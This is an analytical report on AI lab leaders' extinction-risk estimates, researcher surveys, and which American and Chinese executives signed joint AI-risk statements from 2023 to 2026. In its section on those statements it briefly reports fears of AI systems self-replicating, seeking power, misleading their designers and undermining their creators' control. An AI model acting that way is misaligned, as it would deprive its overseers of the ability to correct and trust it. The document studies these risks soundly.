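The table lists the event, period and condition for each of the main American figures. Irving is a former staff member and Williams is a current one, so their figures, like Hubinger's, do not come from company heads.

| Speaker and figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
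| Musk, 20% | Annihilation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk, 10% to 20% | Annihilation by killer robots | 5 to 10 years | Not stated |
| Legg, 5% to 50% | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Someone builds such AI |
| Hubinger, more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Not stated |
| Irving, about 50% | Extinction | Not stated | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Williams, 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

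Amodei's 25% and the "more than 10%" from Hubinger, who works for him, don't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely. Amodei's figure is the chance that things go really badly, which is much broader than extinction. He has separately warned Axios that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear because of AI, and his 25% might include economic damage on that scale, a war, or a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. His estimate for extinction alone could therefore be anywhere up to 25%, while Hubinger's figure gives only a minimum.

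Musk's answer to Ted Cruz is the closest match to Hubinger's because both are about everyone dying within roughly a decade, though Musk's is only about robots.

The same person can give different percentages for different events. In a blog post in April 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. A person's estimate can also change depending on whether it accounts for other people's views. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said that his own impression was above 50%, but that his estimate fell to between 10% and 20% when he took other people's views into account. Either man could therefore appear in a list of p(doom) figures at about 20% or about 50%.

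These details tend to disappear when other people repeat a number. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year timeframe from Hubinger's post, but CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left it out. Both headlines also attach the 10% to the word "could", which Hubinger had used in a separate sentence. Read literally, they describe a chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone.

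Some of the disagreement is real, however. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with LeCun, at effectively zero. Using the same definition would probably not close that gap. Field surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary, this lack of exposure explains part of the disagreement, and the experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

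### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys have an advantage over collections of quotations because many people answer the same question. The best-known figures come from the research group AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those contacted responded, or 2,778 people.

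Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. In all three, the event was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

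The most quoted figures are the mean of 14.4% and the median of 5% in the middle row. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so "the average researcher says 14%" is misleading about the typical researcher's answer. The question also includes disempowerment, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

The bottom row is odd because losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances of any kind. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, and the gap is too big to put down to chance. Presumably the words "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind and made it feel likely. Adding "within the next 100 years" hardly changed the answers. Respondents may expect any disaster to come this century, or they may have paid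 little attention to the time limit.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events, which an executive interviewed on stage doesn't see.

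Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from harms like discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint may be a good reason to spend less time on the question, but it doesn't show that the answers are too high. There would be better reason to doubt them if worried people were more willing to take part. To limit this, the researchers kept their invitations vague and paid participants $50, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

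The survey is also old. Its respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but AI had done so by 2026. Their views on extinction may have changed a good deal since the survey.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a repeat of the survey in 2024, with results "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared. Other recent surveys used different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The wording differs too much for these figures to measure a rise, but they do suggest that researchers have become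 more worried.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not their main worry. That doesn't contradict an estimate such as 5%, because a researcher can give extinction that probability and still worry more about something likelier. AI Impacts' own respondents were most widely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

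The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave a much lower estimate in a 2022 study that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in the 2025 journal version of their paper. Their median for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Both groups were estimating extinction alone, which may partly explain why their figures are below the survey's 5%.

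Growiec and Prettner cite a more recent figure from the forecasting site Metaculus. In March 2026, its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner compare this with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI, which they also describe as a probability of extinction. Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that people survive, so even specialists who write about p(doom) can confuse the two outcomes.

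None of these surveys gives a figure for China. The closest is Grace and colleagues' breakdown by where respondents took their first degree. The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. The Asian group includes people who studied in India, Japan and South Korea, and some who have since moved to American labs. On a broader question about the effects of advanced AI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both the Asian and North American groups. This evidence is thin, but it does not support the idea that researchers from Asia are less worried.

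### Whether p(doom) is worth using

Some people who take the danger seriously want to drop the term "p(doom)" because it is so ambiguous. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King argues that it confuses even those who use it often. He imagines a conversation in which two speakers use "doom" for different events, so one wrongly concludes that the other thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of being disempowered. Readers who commented on the post also disagreed about whether "existential" covers disempowerment. King also thinks that p(doom) is bad rhetoric, since opponents who want AI to develop faster can dismiss it as a made-up number.

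Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that every p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something, but that a television viewer who hears "one in five" will understandably take it for a measured likelihood, like the failure rate of a machine. Hinton told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anybody who gives such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess". The article adds that some people use the term mainly to signal that they belong to the group that talks this way. In those cases, a high number may reflect a person's social circle more than their forecast.

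It is also hard to test whether people believe their own estimates, because a common test, offering a bet, doesn't work for extinction. Normally, if you think an event has a 20% chance, you should be willing to pay up to about 20 cents for a promise of a dollar if it happens. But the LessWrong post *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that such a promise is worth nothing if the event is extinction, because nobody would be around to collect. Even someone who was 90% sure of extinction would pay nothing for it.

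Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI extinction risk, would rather ask people what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than ask them for a probability. This is a good question for a company head because the answer can be compared with what the company lobbies for. But it doesn't replace a probability, since two people could want the same treaty while one thinks extinction is nearly certain without it and the other thinks it is only possible.

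The best argument for keeping numbers is that people mean different things by words like "probably" and "very unlikely". For this reason, the LessWrong contributor who wanted separate estimates for superintelligence prefers a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%". For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano in September 2026 as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimates, but a person could call either 2% or 40% a meaningful risk, so it is hard to tell how far his view has moved. A new percentage for the same events would have made the change clear.

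Even a rough number therefore commits a speaker to more than an adjective does. Hubinger can't now say that he only meant the risk was worth thinking about. King is right about bare percentages, but most of the vagueness he complains about would go away if speakers briefly said what they mean, by when, and on what assumption.

### What this means for the comparison with China

No Chinese lab leader appears to have given a percentage, either for extinction or for doom more loosely defined. This doesn't show that they think the risk is zero or small, since a Chinese founder who has never given a figure could privately believe 0.1% or 30%. Altman and Hassabis haven't given a usable percentage either, yet both signed a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

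The numerical gap between the countries also depends on just two company heads, Amodei and Musk. Amodei's figure is for an undefined bad outcome and Musk's is for annihilation, so averaging them into an "American estimate" would make no sense, even if there were a Chinese estimate to compare it with.

If a Chinese company head eventually gives a probability, it may well be for 失控 (loss of control), because that is the usual phrase in official texts. A 20% chance of 失控 could be compared with Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover, but it would be weak evidence of whether the speaker was more or less worried about extinction than Hubinger.

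## Who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published on 30 May 2023. No head of a Chinese AI company appears to have signed it. In its single sentence, the signers agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

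### A short text and an open list

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had already divided the industry with a longer open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers didn't want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Elon Musk signed the letter (Perrigo, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, 2023), as did more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, though few of them worked at the leading AI companies.

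Sam Altman complained that the letter calling for an AI pause lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Sundar Pichai calling the matter "sort of a collective action problem", which presumably means no company would want to stop alone.

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence the next time. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted people to be able to sign even if they disagreed about which dangers mattered most or what to do about them. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also worried that people would object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open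 letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

Meyer offers a less flattering explanation, that company heads liked the short version because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to do anything that might limit their options. He and Hendrycks could both be right, since sincere and insincere people alike find it easier to sign a text without demands.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. Roose reports that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified signers by email or through personal contact. The public could also sign through the Center's web form, which asked for a name, title, affiliation and work email address. The Center then emailed that address to verify it. A copy of the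 page from 31 May 2023 already has text thanking people for signing and asking them to verify their email, so the form was probably open within a day of publication. The Center published only the names of signers it considered prominent enough, but the head of a large AI company would easily have qualified.

### The American companies

The table lists leaders and senior staff who signed, with their titles at the time. The names come from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page and an earlier copy of it.

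| Company | Head | Others who signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed | Co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba; Mira Murati, chief technology officer |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed | Daniela Amodei, president; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis signed | Shane Legg, co-founder; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer |
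| Google | Sundar Pichai did not sign | James Manyika, a senior vice president |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella did not sign | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer |
| xAI | Elon Musk did not sign | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg did not sign | Two members of staff, neither of them an executive in charge of AI |

Many people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement besides the chief executives. Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their concerns only in private. The Center similarly writes on the statement's page that it is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, which means that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. Executives who think they are alone in worrying have a good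 reason to keep quiet, and a list of several hundred names removes that reason by showing them that others share their concern.

The two xAI co-founders who signed were not yet on the list on 31 May 2023, and Musk launched the company that July. According to Time's article *Dan Hendrycks*, xAI made Hendrycks its safety adviser, which may be how the two came to sign.

The Center pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, and Roose noted that Yann LeCun, who then led the company's AI research, was missing. The two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, appear only on later copies.

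Some of the signatories' job titles are out of date. Mustafa Suleyman ran a start-up called Inflection AI when he signed, and the Center for AI Safety still described him that way in January 2026, long after he had moved to Microsoft. A name on the list is evidence about 2023 and doesn't show who leads a company now or what its current leaders think.

### The Chinese signers

TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signers on 31 May 2023. They were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who appears on the list as Yi Zeng.

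Zhang, the former president of Baidu, is the closest to a Chinese company head among the signatories, though he signed with his university title. That October he helped convene the first of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

TechNode's count left out Brian Tse, who appeared on the Center for AI Safety's list that same day, identified as chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI). Tse is a Chinese chief executive, but Concordia works on AI safety and does not train leading models.

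At least two employees of Chinese AI companies signed later. Hongwei Qin was a research director at SenseTime, best known for face recognition, and Hongyi Zhang was a research scientist at ByteDance. Neither was on the list on 31 May 2023, but both were by 2024. ByteDance also employs researchers outside China, and the list doesn't show where Zhang worked. Neither Qin nor Zhang was a lab leader, so they are comparable to the Google DeepMind research staff who signed, not to Hassabis.

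Readers who search the list quickly could also mistake Alvin Wang Graylin, whose name appears further down, for a Chinese AI lab leader. He signed as "China President" of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets.

None of the heads of the eight Chinese companies compared here was on the list on 31 May 2023 or among the prominent names at the top of it in January 2026. A signature from Robin Li of Baidu or Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek would have made news, and there seems to have been no such news.

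### How Zeng and the Chinese press presented it

Zeng explained his signature in an essay that the state-run newspaper Global Times printed on 4 June 2023. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, also carries the essay, under the title *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He wrote that neither the statement nor the March letter was meant to hold AI back. He presented safety as a condition for AI's "steady and healthy development", a phrase the Chinese government was unlikely to object to.

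He goes further than the statement, writing that developers have an obligation to ensure that AI poses no existential risk. In the long term, he writes, a superintelligence might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources. In the short term, AI that understands nothing might threaten human survival without recognising it, and people might not notice in time. He also mentions autonomous weapons, and AI that exploits hostility and prejudice between people.

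Zeng considers the short-term danger more urgent, unlike most people who worry about extinction. He never explains how a system without real intelligence could kill everyone rather than just a great many people. But he clearly thinks extinction is possible, and he wants a global AI safety committee with every country on it. He concedes that perhaps only a minority had signed, and hopes the majority will follow.

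Ten days later, Global Times printed a very different view in *Be wary of AI regulation turning into a new tool for hegemony* (2023). A research fellow at a state think tank in Beijing attributes the first half of the sentence to the United States and Europe and accuses them of trying to write the rules for AI before China can. The attribution is wrong, since the sentence came from a non-profit and three Chinese academics had signed it. Still, a Chinese executive who read the article would have learned that some people at home saw the statement as part of an effort to contain China.

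Other coverage was more neutral. Bove (2023), in a report that Fortune's Chinese edition ran on 3 June, used the word 灭绝 (extinction) in describing the statement. The report also covered critics, some of whom suspected chief executives of using the subject to distract people from AI's present harms.

The March letter had been received fairly warmly in China. A commentator in China Daily, another state newspaper, called for pressing a "suspension button" on giant AI systems. Zeng signed the letter, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements from an American research non-profit. So did several other people in mainland China and Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports that one was Chen Yongli, founder of Edgenesis, a start-up that works on internet-connected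 devices. The founder of Qihoo 360, a much larger internet security company, dismissed the letter.

Zeng and his colleagues also surveyed opinion on the letter for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), collecting anonymous online answers from 566 people across China by 4 April. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of attitudes among elite Chinese students reports that 27.4% of the 566 supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and compares this with an estimate that 51% of American adults would support a pause. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed, but a pause evidently had some support in China as well.

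### What a signature shows

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed the statement but wrote two days after its release that he didn't believe AI could cause extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought all three belonged in the same category, and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admits that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list of signatories in 2024.

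Most signers presumably read the sentence more carefully than Schneier did, but it gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, and people with very different estimates signed it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, had recently put his p(doom) at about 2%. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, puts his at 99%.

Aaronson's signature is consistent with his probability estimate, because a person can think disaster is very unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority. The world has about eight billion people, so even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

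A signature is most informative when the leader has otherwise said little about extinction. Altman had already given blunter warnings, so his signature added hardly anything. The sentence Hassabis signed in 2023 is probably his clearest public statement on extinction. Amodei's signature is less informative than Hassabis's but more informative than Altman's, because Amodei has given percentages, but for vaguer outcomes.

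### What a missing signature shows

Musk didn't sign, although he was worried at the time. On 16 June 2023, at a technology conference in France, he warned of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless when creating AGI, though he thought a good outcome was more likely. He also said he had never expected anyone to agree to the six-month pause and had supported it "for the record". He very probably knew of the statement, since two of his co-founders signed it and Hendrycks went on to advise his company. His absence is unexplained, but the reason can't be that he thought extinction was impossible.

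Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Pichai, none of whom signed, each ran a publicly traded company in May 2023 (in Musk's case, Tesla). OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and Hassabis ran a division of Google's parent company. The head of a listed company who warns that a product might cause extinction has to answer to shareholders, which may be why Google and Microsoft left signing to senior deputies. Running a listed company didn't rule out signing, since Dustin Moskovitz signed as chief executive of Asana, a listed software company, but Asana doesn't build leading AI models.

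The heads of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but neither did Zuckerberg, Nadella or Pichai, who also ran listed companies. The difference in signatories between the two countries comes from companies that exist mainly to build AI, and China had few well-established ones in May 2023. Liang Wenfeng had not yet launched DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI was only a few months old. They could have signed later, as the founders of xAI did, but by then the news coverage had passed.

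It is unclear whether anyone asked the heads of Chinese labs to sign. Roose's account of how the text spread mentions no Chinese company, and the Center doesn't appear to have said whether it approached any. Nobody strictly needed an invitation, because people could sign through a web form. But few chief executives fill in a foreign charity's form unprompted, and the American lab heads probably heard about the statement from colleagues or the organisers.

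The weight of a missing signature depends on how likely the person was to sign if they were worried. Suppose you start with a 50% estimate that an executive takes extinction risk seriously. If he runs a well-connected American lab, he might have a 60% chance of signing if he takes the risk seriously and a 2% chance if he doesn't, so his missing signature should lower your estimate to about 29%. If he runs a Chinese company that nobody contacted, the chances might be 5% and 1%, and your estimate should fall only to about 49%. These inputs are invented, but with any similar numbers the missing Chinese signatures are very weak evidence of disbelief.

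LeCun has openly rejected the idea of AI extinction, so it is clear why he did not sign. None of the eight Chinese company heads seems to have given a reason for not signing, so their absence is weaker evidence of their views.

Fear of punishment is a possible explanation, but Zeng belonged to a national committee on AI governance when he signed, and his standing doesn't seem to have suffered. In February 2026 he was still arguing for caution in a state media interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). On 30 April he and Krueger spoke about existential risk at a public meeting in the US Capitol, according to *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. A company head has more to lose than a professor whose job includes thinking about AI ethics, so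 Zeng's experience may not have reassured Robin Li. Still, some Chinese company leaders later signed other joint texts, mostly with less alarming wording.

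## Joint statements that Chinese company leaders have signed

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has signed two international statements that mention existential risk or extinction. The first came from a scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and the second was an October 2025 petition against superintelligence. No other head of the eight Chinese companies appears to have signed either, though other Chinese executives have signed related statements.

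| Text | Date and place | Wording on the danger | Chinese company signers | Signers from the five American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red-lines statement | March 2024, Beijing | "catastrophic or even existential risks" | Zhang Peng of Zhipu; Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024, Seoul | Severe risks | Zhipu, as a company | All five, as companies |
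| Venice statement | September 2024, Venice | AI safety as a "global public good" | Tang Jie of Zhipu | One Anthropic researcher |
| Shanghai statement | July 2025, Shanghai | AI may "escape our control" | Zhu Yibo of StepFun | One Anthropic researcher; an outside adviser to xAI |
| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025, online | "potential human extinction", in the preamble | Zhang Peng of Zhipu | 15 staff, no leaders |
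| London statement | April 2026, London | Mass casualties; loss of control as a later risk | Unclear | Unclear |

### The Beijing red-lines statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts agree on a statement about AI risk. Ya-Qin Zhang, the former Baidu president, helped start the series in October 2023. No head of an AI company signed the first statement.

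The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a Chinese research institute. FAR.AI describes the meeting in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens with the warning that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It gives misuse and loss of control as the causes. "Existential" is a little weaker than "extinction", but the Beijing text gives a rough period, which the 2023 extinction statement did not. It then proposes five red lines. No AI system should:

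- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Most of the demands that follow are for governments, which should register the largest models and training runs and keep countries with weaker rules out of global markets. Two are for companies, which would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines and should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. Zhang Peng was therefore asking his own company, among others, to spend that much.

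He may not have meant the figure of one third literally, since two of the most committed signers proposed less. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and a former head of the software company Kingsoft, asked for at least 10% or 15% in remarks published later that month, and gave the possibility of human extinction as his reason. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that this is less than the third he had just endorsed, as is a similar proposal by Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang Hongjiang's remark is a clearer statement about extinction than anything in the text he signed, but he was speaking as a former executive.

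Twenty-four people signed, including Zhang Peng and Li Hang. Concordia AI found their signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. It added that the text has no binding requirements, so signing it did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any concrete safety measure. Both points seem right.

Li Hang ran ByteDance's research but not the company, so he was not a lab leader in the sense used here. Similarly, senior deputies at Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement in 2023, but their chief executives did not. The heads of two other Chinese firms, RealAI and AsiaInfo, also signed in Beijing, but neither firm trains leading models.

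On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives and discussed existential risk with them. The executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, who is not among the 24 signers. FAR.AI's announcement describes the officials as enthusiastic but does not mention how the executives reacted. Some Chinese company heads have heard the argument directly from people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason for their silence.

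### From Seoul to Shanghai

The British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul commitments at a summit they hosted in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure severe risks and when it would consider a risk intolerable. The promise is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking it. It is still more demanding than the Beijing text, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework.

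EA Crux Project's wiki page *International AI Safety Summits* lists Zhipu and all five American companies as signers, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. It shows no published framework for Zhipu, IBM, Mistral or Samsung. Nvidia joined after the summit, and the list may omit others, so Zhipu may not have been the only Chinese signer. DeepSeek was little known abroad in May 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone invited it.

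Tang Jie signed the next IDAIS statement in Venice that September, as Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua University. The statement describes AI safety as a "global public good" and calls on governments to agree on how they would handle an AI emergency. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, among the signers, but not Zhang Peng this time.

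The statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was more urgent. Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but this one says that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". It calls for limits on AI behaviour that other countries can verify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names one signer from a Chinese model developer, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. He counts as a lab leader if StepFun's models are considered leading, but StepFun is not among the eight companies compared here, and none of those eight companies' heads signed. After the meeting, the scientists again met executives of Chinese technology companies and presented the statement to them.

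Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a purely domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by the time an updated version was released in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, the companies promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The updated version adds a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but does not define those risks. Concordia AI's description does not mention extinction or loss of control.

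The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, helps run the domestic commitments. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement that same month. The statement warns about AI that undermines human control, but the commitments his institution promotes are much blander. This is some evidence that the wording of a Chinese text depends on its purpose and audience as well as on what the people behind it believe.

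In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called for international red lines on AI, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists Baidu among the signers' present or past employers. It doesn't name the head of any Chinese company, and the Baidu mention could refer to a former employee.

### The Superintelligence Statement

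The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Its preamble lists concerns that the pursuit of superintelligence has raised, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to "even potential human extinction".

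The Superintelligence Statement uses the word "extinction" in its preamble but not in the call itself, so a person could sign it and still think extinction very unlikely. The Beijing text commits its signers to a stronger claim about the danger, because its first sentence asserts that existential risk is possible, but to much less on policy.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight AI companies lists Zhang Peng as a signer. It also lists six current staff members of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of those three companies' leaders. The institute found no signers from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business.

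This evidence comes from the organiser, which had an interest in naming a chief executive. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report on the release, names Ya-Qin Zhang and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao as Chinese signers but doesn't mention Zhang Peng. He may have signed later, or the reporter may not have recognised him. The record is probably still right, since Zhipu could easily have exposed a false claim about its chief executive.

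The heads of three American labs signed a statement on extinction in 2023 and no Chinese head did, but in 2025 a Chinese head signed a statement that no American head signed. The 2023 statement was a single sentence that made no demands, whereas the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which several American companies openly want to build. Meta had even put the word "superintelligence" in the name of its AI division. Sam Altman's missing signature shows that he did not support the ban, but not that he had stopped worrying about extinction, since he still ranked superintelligence as the greatest threat that same month.

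### Zhang Peng's remark of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, three weeks before the statement came out, Zhang Peng was asked about superintelligence as Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model. Altman had just predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang answered that the concept was too vague to tie to a specific timeline, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He said that matching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 "might mean surpassing humans in one or several aspects", while AI would probably still fall far short in many others.

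Newspapers summarised Zhang's comments in opposite ways. The Standard opens by saying that superintelligence may be available by 2030, though with limits. Free Malaysia Today ran the same Reuters report under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). That headline is closer to what Zhang said, because an AI that falls far short of people in many areas isn't superintelligent by the usual definition.

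Zhang's remark and his signature are easy to reconcile if he thinks superintelligence is dangerous but not close. If he is right that nobody will have built it by 2030, a ban would have little effect on Zhipu before then. Altman would give up much more by signing, because he expects to build superintelligence within a few years.

Nothing in Zhang's remark suggests that he was alarmed. He was launching a product, and he spoke about the limits of AI in 2030 without mentioning its dangers. A more worried reading is also possible, because someone who can't tell when a dangerous technology will arrive has a reason to want rules in place early, and Zhang's refusal to give a date leaves open that it could arrive quite soon.

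Zhipu may have had competitive reasons to sign. It was trying to catch up with richer American companies, and a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems would hold back the leaders more than the companies behind them. Signing also associated Zhipu with safety a few months before it sold shares in Hong Kong. But other Chinese companies had these motives too, and the Institute found no signers from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which suggests that the motives were not strong.

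The two positions are in some tension, since a concept too vague to put a date on might also be too vague to ban. Zhang could reply that regulators can define a threshold without knowing when anyone will reach it. He could also have changed his mind in October, but there is no need to assume so. Most likely, he sees superintelligence as a distant danger and was happy to support a restriction that would not affect his company soon. He had already signed the Beijing statement 19 months earlier, which makes it harder to dismiss the later signature as an accident or a publicity exercise.

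### The texts of 2026

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The statement focuses on misuse. It predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that AI may soon let far more people attempt mass-casualty biological attacks. It mentions loss of control near the end, among the risks still ahead.

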